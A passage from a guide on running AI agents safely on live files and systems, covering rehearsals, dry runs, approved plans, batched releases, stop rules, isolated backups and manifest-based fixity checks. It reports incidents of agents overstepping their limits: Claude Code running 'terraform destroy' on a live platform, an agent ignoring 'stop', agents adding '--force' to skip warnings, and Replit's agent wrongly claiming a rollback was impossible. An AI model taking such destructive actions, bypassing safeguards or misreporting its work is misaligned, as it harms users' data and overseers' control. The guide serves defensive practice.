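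Counting files instead of runs overstates the evidence from a rehearsal. An agent that renames 2,000 files with one script has passed one trial, not 2,000, because a single error in the script could have affected every file. Runs can also influence one another, because some harnesses save notes from one session for the next. The tester should therefore restore the harness's own files along with the test data between runs.

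The figures apply only to jobs like the ones in the rehearsal, in session length as well as in files. When OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, it placed several related tasks between a first task and a last one. Moderate breaches of the agent's authority, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. A hundred clean runs of one task each would therefore be weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it works through a dozen tasks in a single session.

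A comparison script that misses some failures also makes the agent look safer than it is. If the script detects only four out of five equally common kinds of damage, the failure rate after 100 clean runs could be as high as nearly 4%, instead of 3%. The tester can check the script by damaging a few files on purpose, for example by cutting the end off a contract or swapping two names, and confirming that it reports each one.

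Finally, a vendor can update a model or harness between the rehearsal and the live job, sometimes without changing its name. OpenAI warns in its system cards that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it published at launch. The results for GPT-5.3-Codex show that a new version can improve on one test and get worse on another.

### When to repeat the rehearsal

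A clean rehearsal is evidence about one combination of model, harness, instructions, tools and data. If any of these changes, the old runs and the next live job may no longer have the same failure rate, and the calculation no longer applies. This leads to a simple rule: repeat the full rehearsal, with the count back at zero, whenever

1. the model or the harness has a new version;
2. someone has changed the agent's instructions, tools or permissions;
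3. the live data has a feature that the test data lacked, such as a new file type or a much larger folder;
4. the agent makes an unintended change in live use.

To apply the rule, the tester has to record the versions and settings with the results. If the vendor allows it, the tester can also keep the model and harness at the tested versions and turn off automatic updates.

Some vendors change a model without announcing it, so a shorter check is worth running before each large job. It should include every case that has caused a failure before. Thirty runs have about a 96% chance of showing at least one failure if the agent fails 10% of the time, but only about a 45% chance if it fails 2% of the time. A short check can therefore catch an update that has broken something badly, but it can't replace the full rehearsal after a known change.

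## Previews, small batches and backups in the first live runs

After 100 rehearsals without a failure, the agent's failure rate could still be about 3%, and the live folder may contain something the test copy lacked. The first live runs should therefore be small, easy to inspect beforehand and reversible. Inspection starts with a dry run, which lists the intended operations without performing them.

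### Dry runs and plans

Many tools have a built-in dry run. On Linux and macOS, `rsync` copies one folder to another. With the option `--delete`, it also deletes anything in the destination that isn't in the source, so an empty source folder would empty the destination. The command `rsync -a --delete --dry-run --itemize-changes new/ archive/` prints a line for each file that a real run would copy or delete, without changing anything.

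PowerShell, the Windows shell, has a similar switch called `-WhatIf`. `Remove-Item C:\Scans\old -Recurse -WhatIf` prints a line saying that it would remove the folder. It doesn't list the contents, so the line looks the same whether the folder holds three files or 3,000. The switch also works only for commands that support it. If a script starts an ordinary program, that program runs for real.

Even an accurate preview can miss how operations affect each other. If a script moves twelve files called `scan001.pdf` into one folder, a dry run may list twelve harmless moves because the folder doesn't contain a file with that name yet. In the real run, each move after the first could overwrite the previous file.

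Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers and databases, makes the preview a separate step. The user writes text files describing the resources they want, and Terraform records the resources it already manages in a state file. `terraform plan` compares the description with the state file and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. `terraform apply` carries out the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state file.

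The same pattern works for a folder of contracts. The agent writes its plan to a file with one operation per line, a person reviews it, and a script carries out exactly those lines. Asking the agent "what would you do?" is a much weaker check, because the agent may do something different when it starts work.

### The DataTalks.Club loss

In February 2026, Claude Code was trying to remove duplicates when a wrong record led Terraform to delete DataTalks.Club's live course platform, as mentioned earlier. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, in his newsletter alexeyondata. Claude Code had advised keeping his new website separate from the course platform, but sharing one cloud setup would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

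1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran `terraform plan`, Terraform had no record of any existing resources and planned to create everything from scratch.
2. The agent started to apply the plan. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He asked the agent to identify the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tools and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer.
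4. The agent unpacked that folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent then gave up deleting resources individually and ran `terraform destroy`, explaining that this would be "cleaner and simpler". Terraform deleted the database, the network and the servers that ran the platform.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened because the missing old state file was restored. `terraform destroy` then removed 2.5 years of homework and projects, whereas with the new laptop's state file it would have removed only what Terraform had just created.

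A preview could show warning signs at both steps. The first plan listed resources that already existed, but Grigorev recognised the problem only after the agent had started applying the plan. A plan for the second step would have listed the live database, but according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform didn't wait for anyone to read the list.

A person reviewing a plan should therefore compare its totals with something they know independently. If a company has had a database for years, a plan to create one is suspicious. If a folder holds 20,000 contracts and the plan lists only 400, the agent has probably missed some subfolders.

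### Tying a plan to the data it came from

A correct plan can become wrong while it waits for approval. Someone may edit a contract, or save a new file under a name the plan was about to use. To catch such changes, the plan can record the conditions each operation depends on, and the script can check them again immediately before acting.

| Planned operation | What the plan records | Condition for going ahead |
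|---|---|---|
| rename `scan044.pdf` to `2024-03-02 lease.pdf` | the hash of `scan044.pdf` | the hash is the same and no file has the new name |
| delete `lease copy.pdf` as a duplicate of `lease.pdf` | the hashes of both files | both files still exist with the same hash |
| change the phone number of customer 101 | version 7 of the customer's record | the record is still at version 7 |

If a condition fails, the script skips the operation and reports it. It should also record a hash of the approved plan, so that nobody can change the plan between approval and execution.

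A file can still change in the short time between checking it and modifying it. A database can prevent this problem by checking and updating a record in one command, such as an update that applies only if the version is still 7. For files, `mv -n` won't replace an existing file, but it may skip the move without an error, so the script has to confirm that the file moved.

Terraform has a partial version of this protection. `terraform plan -out=changes.tfplan` saves a plan, and Terraform won't apply it if the state file has changed since. If Grigorev's agent had saved a plan to delete the duplicates, Terraform should have rejected it after the agent swapped the state files. But the check would not have stopped the first mistake, because the record was missing at both the plan and apply steps. It also doesn't detect changes someone makes directly on the cloud provider's website, since those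 don't alter the state file.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured what can happen when an edit isn't tied to the text it is meant to change. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and specified the correct result of each in advance. Before applying each edit, he shifted lines or changed the indentation in the file, as if someone had modified it after the agent read it.

| How the edit identifies its target | Correct result in the changed file | Wrong change without an error |
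|---|---|---|
| line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| exact quotation of the old text | 17.6% | 0% |
| quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

After a shift of one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 still runs after someone adds a line at the top, but it replaces the wrong lines. An edit that quotes the old text either finds it or stops with an error, and the agent can then reread the file. Edits that named the function to replace hit another function with the same name in 12.7% of cases, even in files that nobody had changed.

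The closest-match method seems a good compromise for single edits, but its silent error rate rose to 39% for edits with several parts. Quoting can also fail. If the quoted text appears twice and the program changes the first match, about 2% of edits go wrong. Althoubi built a stricter program that refuses to edit unless one match is clearly the best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the closest-match method.

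The changes were artificial and the files were code, so the percentages may not hold for contracts. Contracts often repeat the same clause, so the rule about refusing ambiguous matches matters more for them.

### Checking commands before they run

The same study tested an automatic check on 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid. Althoubi had made the rest invalid by giving them a nonexistent program, malformed syntax or an option the program doesn't have. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. It took about 2.5 milliseconds per command.

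Checking a command's syntax and whether its program exists caught half of the invalid commands, with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from comparing options with each program's help text, which didn't always list every option in a form the check could read. Ignoring one ambiguous type of option cut the false alarms to 7.0% and missed no additional errors, but none of the test errors involved that type, so the test couldn't show whether ignoring it would let such errors through.

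False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in practice than in the test, where four-fifths of the commands were invalid. If only 20 of an agent's next 1,000 commands were invalid, the check would catch about 19 of them but also flag 98 valid ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. Althoubi suggests that only the two exact checks should block a command and that the third should give a warning instead, which seems right.

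The check is less useful for preventing data loss, because it tests whether a command is valid, not whether anyone wants its effect. The command quoted earlier that wiped a user's Mac would pass. A file agent also needs a check that expands the path, follows any links, counts the files the command would delete, and refuses the command if any are outside the folder the agent is working on.

### When to ask a person

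Some decisions need a person, such as which of two drafts to keep. But Zhong and colleagues found that people who face hundreds of approval prompts tend to approve them all.

One remedy is to ask the user to confirm only the actions that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Amazon on simulated airline and retail customer service. Changes such as cancelling a booking made up 14 to 18% of the agent's steps, so the system interrupted the user in about one turn in six. Before each change, a second model described the action in ordinary language and asked for confirmation. SABER also reminded the agent of the relevant rules just before it acted, and trimmed old parts of the conversation.

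The researchers corrected errors in the benchmark and then compared three models with and without SABER. The figures show the share of tasks completed correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Retail, without SABER | Retail, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
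| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The weakest model gained the most, and Claude got slightly worse on retail tasks. Newer models may gain less. In another test, with Qwen3-Thinking on airline tasks, the reminders and the confirmations each added about 10 percentage points alone and about 20 together. On retail tasks, either one alone worked better than both together.

Cuadron and colleagues also compared failed runs with successful ones. Each extra or missing change, compared with a correct solution, cut the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by 55 to 96%, depending on the model and the type of task. Each extra or missing lookup cut them by 1 to 19%. The difference is partly due to the benchmark, which scores a run mainly on the final state of the database, and a needless lookup doesn't change that. The result still fits file agents, because an extra deletion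 may do harm that an extra search of a folder does not.

The study's larger weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer. A simulated customer doesn't get bored with confirmation requests, so the study supports asking at the right moments but can't show whether real people would keep reading the requests. A 300-step session would still produce about 50 of them.

The content of the question matters too. Grigorev found his agent's reason for running `terraform destroy` logical: if Terraform had created the duplicates, Terraform should remove them. But the explanation left out which state file was in use. A list of the resources about to be destroyed would have given him something he could recognise. The list should come from the tool or a script, because an agent's description of its own command can contain the same mistake as the command.

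A tool's built-in warnings don't guarantee that a person is involved. Prisma, which makes database software, points out that when a warning blocks an automated run, the error message often includes the option that bypasses it, such as `--force`. An agent trying to finish its task may add that option. Prisma links to a report in which a request to add one field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to the live database. The company has a product to promote, but anyone can check whether their own tools offer such an option. A live run needs an approval step that the agent can't complete itself, such as one requiring a credential that only the reviewer holds.

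Reviewers make far fewer decisions when they approve one plan per batch instead of each command. In a long plan, a script can pick out the exceptions, and the reviewer can then read a random sample of the remaining lines. If 5% of those lines are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong line. To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, the tester can occasionally show them a dummy plan with a few deliberate mistakes and count how many they catch.

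### Releasing the job in batches

Some differences between a rehearsal and live use appear only on the live system. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that shares its name with Amazon's system, lists cloud permissions, access by several users and long-running services among the things its test containers don't fully reproduce. Starting with a few live files limits the damage these differences can do.

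Suppose an agent has to rename 20,000 scanned contracts. It starts with 10 files, then does 100, then 1,000, then the remaining 18,890. After each batch, a script compares the files with a list made beforehand, and the next batch starts only if it finds no unintended changes. The table shows how many files the agent would damage on average, assuming that faults fall on files at random and the script finds every damaged file.

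| Share of files the agent damages | Damaged files if it does all 20,000 at once | Average damaged files in batches | Chance of finding the fault in the first 1,110 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 4.5 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 200 | 4.3 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 7.2 | 67% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 1.8 | 10% |

Batches work very well against common faults but hardly help with the rarest ones, which usually reach the last batch undetected. Splitting that batch into groups of 1,000 would cut the average number of files affected by a 0.1% fault from 7.2 to about 1.5. This would add 18 checks, which a script can run in minutes.

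As with the test data, it is better to choose files for the first batch at random, keep related ones together and add some known difficult cases. The first ten files in alphabetical order may all come from the same scanner and have the same kind of simple name.

Starting a new session for each batch also helps, because it keeps the live sessions no longer than the rehearsed ones. However, the agent might choose a different naming style in a new session. If a script can do the job, the agent can write it during the first batch, and the tester can run it on the other batches without the model.

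Some damage takes time to show. Renaming a contract may break a link in a spreadsheet that somebody opens once a week, and comparing the contracts folder won't reveal it. Waiting a few days after the batch of 100 gives the people who use the files time to notice such problems.

### When a batch doesn't limit the loss

A batch limits the loss only if the agent can't change anything outside it. If the agent has access to all 20,000 contracts but is told to work on ten, one badly written delete command can still remove them all. Grigorev's agent was supposed to remove a few duplicates, but it ran `terraform destroy`, which acts on everything in the state file. A database update without a `WHERE` condition changes every row in the table.

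The batch therefore has to be limited by restricting the agent's access. For files, the tester can copy the batch into a separate folder, give the agent access only to that folder, and move the results back after checking them. For a database, the administrator can create an account that can change only the rows in the batch. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview with Grigorev, similarly presents access boundaries as more important than trying to block every dangerous command.

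Jobs that change something shared are harder to split into small batches. Renaming a single database column affects every program that reads it. For a job like this, a full copy restored from backup and a tested way to undo the change are more useful than a small first batch.

### What should stop the run

The tester should write down the stop rules before the first batch, when nobody is yet keen to finish. The run should stop if:

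- the check after a batch finds any unintended change;
- the plan includes a type of operation the job doesn't need, such as a deletion in a renaming job;
- many files no longer match the plan, which suggests that someone else is working on them or that the plan used an old list;
- the agent tries to change permissions, uses a credential that isn't part of the job, or reaches for a different tool from the one in the rehearsal;
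- the latest backup failed or is older than the current batch.

The rule about a different tool would have stopped Grigorev's agent when it switched from individual deletions to `terraform destroy`.

A script outside the agent should enforce these rules by ending the harness's process and withdrawing the agent's credentials. Typing "stop" isn't reliable, as Summer Yue found when her agent kept deleting emails. Some tools have their own limits. For example, `rsync --max-delete=10` skips any deletions after the tenth and reports an error.

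After a stop, the tester restores the damaged files and looks for the cause. If the fix changes the agent's instructions or tools, the tester rehearses the job again and then restarts it with 10 files.

### Backups the agent can't delete

The first batch should not start without a backup, kept as a separate copy that the agent cannot delete. Grigorev thought his nightly snapshots would protect him, but Amazon's system deleted them along with the database. PocketOS lost its recent backups in a similar way because the interface the agent used also held them, as IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) points out.

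A simple arrangement is for a second computer to log in to the live one and copy the files. The live computer then has no password for the backup, so an agent working there can't find one. If the backup is in cloud storage, it should be in a different account, with old versions kept for a fixed time. A synchronised folder isn't a backup by itself because it copies deletions too, although some services keep earlier versions.

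Vanlightly argues that recovery shouldn't depend on the agent, because the same misunderstanding of the data that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. Jason Lemkin's experience with Replit's agent supports this. In July 2025, he lost live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). As described earlier, the agent said a rollback was impossible, but it worked.

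The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. The guide also warned that a rollback discards everything done after the chosen point, including the user's own edits. Someone who had practised a rollback on a test project would have known both facts without asking the agent. In a reply quoted by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically.

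In October 2026 the Swedish production company Mastiff found out too late that its backup didn't work. It had finished editing a season of the reality show *The Challenge* for the broadcaster TV4 when the edited material disappeared. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, sources who spoke to the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent that Mastiff had given access to its server. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work.

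TV4 disputes the agent's role. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the programme director, Mia Lindqvist, stopped short of ruling out AI. The Insider's Russian report, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, says that Lindqvist first said no agent had acted independently, and that TV4 later announced its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Giving an agent too much access could also count as human error, so the case is weak evidence about AI agents.

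This case is better evidence about backups, because Lindqvist named the failed backup as the main problem. The raw footage survived, but Mastiff has to edit the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027. None of these reports explains why the backup failed. Restoring one finished episode to another machine before anyone reorganised the server might have exposed the fault.

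A restore test means recovering the data to an empty folder or a new server, with the live copy out of reach, and comparing the result with the original. Grigorev now does part of this every night. An hour after Amazon's system makes its regular backup, a program creates a new database from it and counts the rows in one table. This shows that the backup opens and one table is readable, but another table could be empty without anyone noticing. Counting the rows in every table would be an easy improvement. The nightly restore takes 20 to 30 minutes, so he also knows roughly how long a recovery would take. In February he waited 24 hours for Amazon to find and restore a snapshot that he couldn't see.

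## Checking files after a live run

A backup helps only if someone notices that a file needs restoring. After an agent has worked on live files, the most reliable way to find out is to compare a manifest from before the run with one from after it. A manifest is a list of files and their hashes, made at a known time.

Archivists call this kind of comparison a fixity check. The National Digital Stewardship Alliance describes it as a way to verify that nobody has altered a digital object "in an undocumented manner". This definition suits agents because they are supposed to alter files. The approved plan documents the changes they should make, and the check finds any others.

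### Making and comparing the manifests

For a folder called `Photos`, the procedure has six steps:

1. **Pause everything else that writes to the files**, including sync programs and colleagues. In an experiment by Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, file synchronisation added a duplicate folder to an agent's saved results after the run, and the researchers had to exclude that round.
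2. **Make the first manifest** with a separate program, from an account the agent doesn't use. It should cover everything the agent can write to, not just the files it should change.
3. **Move the manifest to a place where the agent can't write**, such as another computer.
4. **Run the agent, then end its process.** Also end any commands it started in the background, since they may still be writing.
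5. **Make the second manifest** with the same program and the same settings.
6. **Compare the two**, path by path, with the plan.

Most computers already have the tools for this:

| Step | Linux | Mac | Windows PowerShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a manifest | `find Photos -type f -exec sha256sum {} +` | `find Photos -type f -exec shasum -a 256 {} +` | `Get-ChildItem Photos -Recurse -File -Force`, with its output sent to `Get-FileHash` |
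| compare two manifests | `sort`, then `diff` | `sort`, then `diff` | `Compare-Object` |

The Linux command `sha256sum -c before.txt` can't replace the last two steps because it reports listed files that are missing or different, but not new files. It would miss a stray copy of a confidential contract.

The free program `hashdeep` can also do both jobs. According to its manual, *hashdeep(1)*, it can hash all files in a folder and its subfolders, then compare them with a saved list and sort them into groups such as new and missing. The manual warns that files with Unicode characters in their names will appear to have moved, so `Zoë.jpg` could cause a false alarm.

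The third step protects the manifest. LOCKSS, a digital preservation project, points out that stored hashes face the same risks as the files they describe. An agent that deletes a folder may delete a manifest inside it. An agent trying to make a failed check pass could generate a new manifest that matches the damaged files. The NDSA's preservation guidelines (copy published by Archifau Cymru, 2026) recommend keeping a copy of the hashes in a separate location and verifying them whenever someone moves or copies the files.

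### BagIt, a standard form of manifest

Libraries and archives often exchange files in a format called BagIt, set out by Kunze, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)*, also known as RFC 8493. A "bag" is an ordinary folder that contains the files in a subfolder called `data`, with a manifest next to it. Each line of the manifest gives a hash and a path, like this one with a shortened hash:

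`9f2c41e7 data/2019/IMG_0412.jpg`

Under the standard, a bag is complete if every file in the manifest is present and the manifest lists every file in `data`. It is valid if every hash also matches. A bag with a truncated photograph is therefore complete but not valid.

BagIt also has a quick check called Payload-Oxum, which combines the total number of bytes with the number of files. A folder of 10,000 photographs taking up 40 GB might have the value `40000000000.10000`. A changed value shows that something is wrong without waiting for the hashes, but the standard still requires the full check before a bag with an unchanged value can be called valid.

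A second manifest can hold the hash of the first to reveal accidental damage to it. Someone could still rewrite both, and Kunze and colleagues state that the format isn't designed to resist deliberate attacks. They suggest adding a digital signature where such attacks are a concern.

Bagger, a tool described by the Library of Congress (2014), can create and validate bags. But turning a live folder into a bag moves the files into `data`, which changes their paths and can break links to them. For a live job, using a manifest of the same form and leaving the files in place is usually easier.

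Two file names that look identical can encode an accent differently. If a copying tool changes the encoding of a name such as Núñez, a simple comparison of the manifests reports the file as missing even though it is there. The comparison script should therefore convert the names in both manifests to the same encoding first.

### The conditions for a correct move

Suppose *P* is the set of paths the agent should move, and the plan gives each path *p* in *P* a new path *f*(*p*). Let *B*(*p*) be the hash of the file at *p* before the run and *A*(*p*) the hash of whatever is there afterwards. The move is correct if:

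- *A*(*f*(*p*)) = *B*(*p*) for every *p* in *P*, so each file arrives with its contents intact;
- *A*(*q*) = *B*(*q*) for every path *q* outside the plan, meaning that it is neither an old path nor a new one, and if there was no file at *q* before, there is none afterwards;
- *f*(*p*) ≠ *f*(*q*) for any two different paths *p* and *q* in *P*, so no two files have the same destination.

Each old path must also be empty afterwards, unless the plan puts another file there. Without this rule, an agent that copied the files instead of moving them would pass. Each destination must be free at the start or hold a file that the plan also moves.

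A script can combine all of these rules by working out what the second manifest should contain. In the Python code below, `before` is a table of paths and hashes, and `plan` is a table of old and new paths.

```python
expected = {p: h for p, h in before.items() if p not in plan}
for old, new in plan.items():
    if new in expected:
        raise SystemExit(f"Two files would end up at {new}")
    expected[new] = before[old]
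```

This code runs before the agent starts and stops if two files would end up in the same place. After the run, the second manifest should match `expected` exactly. This comparison follows the end-to-end argument by checking the final result, regardless of how the agent reached it.

The plan must come from a source other than the agent's own report of what it moved, because otherwise a wrong move would look like a planned one. If the agent is sorting photographs by year, a script can build the plan from the date stored in each photograph. If the job takes more judgement, the tester can use the plan that a person approved before the run.

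The script compares names exactly, so it would miss the collisions described earlier between names that differ only in case. *Unsafe at Any Copy* (Basu, Sampson and colleagues, 2022) tested copying files from a case-sensitive Linux folder to a case-insensitive one. When the original folder contained both `foo` and `FOO`, `tar` and `rsync` kept only one file and gave no warning. `cp` did the same when the user selected the files with a wildcard, but stopped with an error when the user named the whole folder. With `rsync`, the surviving file could keep the name `foo` but hold the contents of `FOO`, so a list of names would suggest that `foo` had been copied correctly.

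Converting all the names to lower case doesn't catch every collision, because some disks treat `floß` and `FLOSS` as the same name, and the rules differ between filesystems. A safer test is to create an empty file for each planned destination in an empty folder on the destination disk, using a command that fails if the file already exists. Any such failure means two names collide.

Basu and colleagues also found a collision that damaged a file with a different name. Four names referred to two files through hard links. After `rsync` copied them, a collision between `zzz` and `ZZZ` replaced the contents of `hfoo`, whose own name did not collide with another. Checking only the names that collided would have missed this, so the comparison has to include every file.

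### An example with 10,000 photographs

An agent sorts 10,000 photographs into folders by year and reports that it moved all 10,000 with no errors. All the photographs are different. Here are three ways the report could be wrong:

- **Collisions.** Two cameras both numbered their pictures from `IMG_0001`, and in 12 cases two photographs from the same year had the same name. One replaced the other each time, so 9,988 files remain.
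- **Truncated files.** The agent's script copied the photographs to another disk, cut 40 of them short and deleted the originals.
- **Exchanged names.** The photograph that belongs at `2019/IMG_0412.jpg` is at `2021/IMG_0977.jpg`, and the other way round.

| Check | 12 collisions | 40 truncated files | Two exchanged names |
|---|---|---|---|
| file count | catches it: 9,988 | misses it: 10,000 | misses it: 10,000 |
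| total bytes | catches it: the total is lower | catches it: the total is lower | misses it: the total is the same |
| set of hashes | catches it: 12 are missing | catches it: 40 are missing and 40 are new | misses it: the set is the same |
| path-by-path hashes | catches it: 12 photographs are missing from the plan's destinations | catches it: 40 paths have the wrong hash | catches it: two paths have the wrong hash |

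Only the path-by-path comparison detects all three. It also identifies the affected files, so the owner can restore 12 photographs from the backup instead of the whole folder.

The simpler checks can miss other changes. Comparing total bytes wouldn't reveal a file whose contents changed but whose length stayed the same. Comparing the set of hashes would miss an overwritten photograph if an identical copy existed elsewhere, though counting how often each hash appears fixes that.

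A general audit tool can miss the exchange too. Every photograph has a new path, so `hashdeep` should report 10,000 moved files after a perfect run. It should report the same if two files have exchanged names, since each hash is still in the list under a different path. The tool detects that a file has moved but doesn't check whether its new path is the intended one.

The counts are still useful for finding corruption. A user's note in Debian's source archive describes an audit of a phone's memory card on which about half the files were corrupt. The audit found 3,411 files with known contents under different names, 2,179 new files and 42,117 missing ones. A corrupt file counts as new because its hash isn't in the manifest. The missing files may not have been lost, since a card may hold only part of a collection. To interpret the counts, someone has to know what the folder should contain.

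### Adapting the check to other jobs

For other jobs the comparison works in the same way, but the permitted differences change.

| Job | What must be true afterwards | List needed before the run |
|---|---|---|
| remove duplicates | every distinct hash still appears at least once, there are no new hashes, and every remaining file is unchanged | folders where the agent may delete copies |
| delete old files | every missing file is on the list, and all other files are unchanged | files that may go, with their hashes |
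| edit files | every changed file is on the list, no files are missing, and there are no new ones | files that may differ, and what may change in them |

All empty files have the same hash, so an agent could delete 50 empty files that a program needs and still pass the duplicate check as long as one remained. The tester should exclude empty files from the job. Some identical files also need to stay where they are, such as a logo that two websites each load from their own folder. Two versions of a photograph at different sizes have different hashes, so removing one requires a deletion list.

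Edits are harder to check, because a hash shows that a file changed but not how. A script can often remove the parts the agent was allowed to change and compare the rest of the two versions. For Baude's lecture notes, it could replace every page number in the old and new text with the same symbol. If the results match, only page numbers changed. A person would still have to check that the new numbers are right.

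Comparing hashes works best with plain text. A Word document is a compressed package that also stores details such as the time of the last edit, so saving it can change the hash even if the text stays the same. For Word files, the script should extract and compare the text, and a person should check a few documents for lost formatting or comments.

Programs also create and change files as a side effect of running. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark that looks for unrequested changes by coding agents, filters out cache files and then uses manual inspection for changed text files, since a program can alter those by accident. For a live run, the list of files to ignore should be short and specific, because ignoring every file whose name starts with a dot would hide the loss of a settings file.

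### What hashes of the contents miss

A file can have the right contents at the right path and still have lost other important information, mostly metadata, which the filesystem stores separately from the contents. The commands below are for Linux.

| What can change | Possible harm | How to list it |
|---|---|---|
| permissions and owner | other people can open a private file, or its owner can't | `getfacl -R Photos` |
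| timestamps | the only record of when someone took a photograph is lost | `find Photos -type f -printf '%T+ %p\n'` |
| symbolic links | a link leads nowhere after its target moves | `find Photos -xtype l` lists broken links |
| hard links | two names that shared one file become separate copies | `find Photos -type f -links +1` |
| extended attributes, such as tags and comments | labels that someone added by hand disappear | `getfattr -R -d -m - Photos` |
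| empty folders | a program can't find a folder it expects | `find Photos -type d -empty` |

The tester can save these lists with the first manifest and compare them afterwards, using the plan to match old and new paths. Empty folders need their own list because BagIt manifests list only files. BagIt users often put a small placeholder file in a folder they want to keep.

Copying files can unintentionally loosen their permissions. In one example from Basu and colleagues, the folder `dir` was private and the folder `DIR` was open to everyone. Copying them to a disk that treats upper and lower case as the same merged the two folders and applied the open permissions to both sets of files. Hashes of the files' contents would not have shown the change in permissions.

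Checking files can change them. Orbis Cascade Alliance's *Storage & Geographic Location* warns that opening files may alter them or their embedded metadata. Reading a file to compute its hash doesn't change its contents, but it may update the time of last access. Checking a read-only snapshot avoids the problem.

**References from other files.** Moving a photograph can break a web page or photo catalogue that uses its old path, just as renaming a contract can break a link in a spreadsheet. Before the run, the tester can search the rest of the disk for the name of the old folder:

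`grep -rlF "Photos/Unsorted" /home/anna`

This lists the files that contain that text, but it will miss references inside compressed formats such as Excel workbooks, and relative paths that leave out the folder name. The program that uses the files is often a better test. Many photo catalogues can list the pictures they can't find, and a website owner can run a program that follows every link.

**Earlier damage.** Matching hashes show that a file stayed the same, but it may already have been damaged before the run. If a photograph lost its lower half last year, both manifests will contain the hash of the damaged version. The empty cloud placeholders described earlier cause a similar problem. Every empty file has a SHA-256 hash that begins `e3b0c442`, so searching the first manifest for that prefix can help find them. A script can also try to open each photograph before the run and list those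 that fail. An older backup may still have good versions.

### Checking very large stores

Computing a hash means reading the whole file, so the time depends mostly on the amount of data. If a disk reads 150 MB per second, hashing 40 GB takes about four and a half minutes. Hashing 10 TB takes about 18.5 hours, and the procedure requires doing it twice. The University of Melbourne's *Fixity checking* notes that hashing can also put a considerable load on processors and storage systems. Even so, 88% of the NDSA members who responded to a survey reported by the Library of Congress (2012) were doing some form of fixity checking.

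Comparing file sizes path by path is much faster, because the filesystem already stores the sizes. This would probably catch all three faults in the photograph example. Two compressed photographs rarely have the same number of bytes, so the exchanged pair would show up as two wrong sizes. But comparing sizes wouldn't catch a changed digit in a text file, or an exchange of two uncompressed scans with the same dimensions.

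Hashing a random sample also saves time, but like a random set of test files, it can easily miss rare faults. The table shows the chance that a sample of the 10,000 photographs would contain none of the affected ones.

| Photographs checked | 12 lost | 40 truncated | Two exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 69% | 30% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 1.5% | 81% |
| 3,000 | 1.4% | almost 0% | 49% |

The tester should choose the sample from the first manifest, not from the folder after the run, because a sample of the remaining files would miss any lost photographs.

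A sensible compromise for a large store is to compare all paths and sizes, hash every file the agent could have rewritten, and sample the rest. Moving a file within one disk usually changes only its name, while moving it to another disk copies the contents, which is riskier. On the ZFS filesystem, `zfs diff` can list what has changed since a snapshot without rereading every file. A full comparison of irreplaceable files is usually worth an overnight wait.

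### Keeping the checker independent

If the agent writes the script that checks its work, the script may repeat the agent's mistake. Suppose the agent looks for photographs whose names end in `.jpg` and overlooks 300 that end in `.JPG`. If its script also counts only `.jpg` files, the counts will match and the check will miss the 300 photographs.

Li and colleagues measured how reliable such scripts are on 30 file tasks. For each task, Claude invented examples of right and wrong results and wrote a program to tell them apart. The programs agreed with the benchmark's own checks on all 141 invented results. They also agreed on 113 of the 122 results that agents later produced by doing the tasks, but accepted three wrong results and rejected six correct ones.

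One of the accepted failures came from a task to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder in each empty folder. The checking program listed only five of the eight empty folders, so it passed a result in which the other three were missing. The invented examples hadn't exposed this gap. The 122 results aren't a random sample, because the researchers kept only those the checking programs had scored highest in each round, but the perfect score on the invented examples was still too optimistic.

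Running the checker in a new session helps somewhat. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had a model write three small programs and tests for them, then planted 46 faults in reference versions of the programs. They ran each condition five times.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| the session that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| a new session of the same model, without seeing the program | 90.6% |
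| a new session of the same model, first without and then with the program | 95.4% |
| a model from another company, first without and then with the program | 85.1% |

The original tests missed some faults because the model had handled a subtle case correctly but never tested it. Using another company's model didn't help here, but the study compared only one pair of models, and the second may have been weaker at this work. Because these tests checked software, the percentages may not hold for scripts that check moved files.

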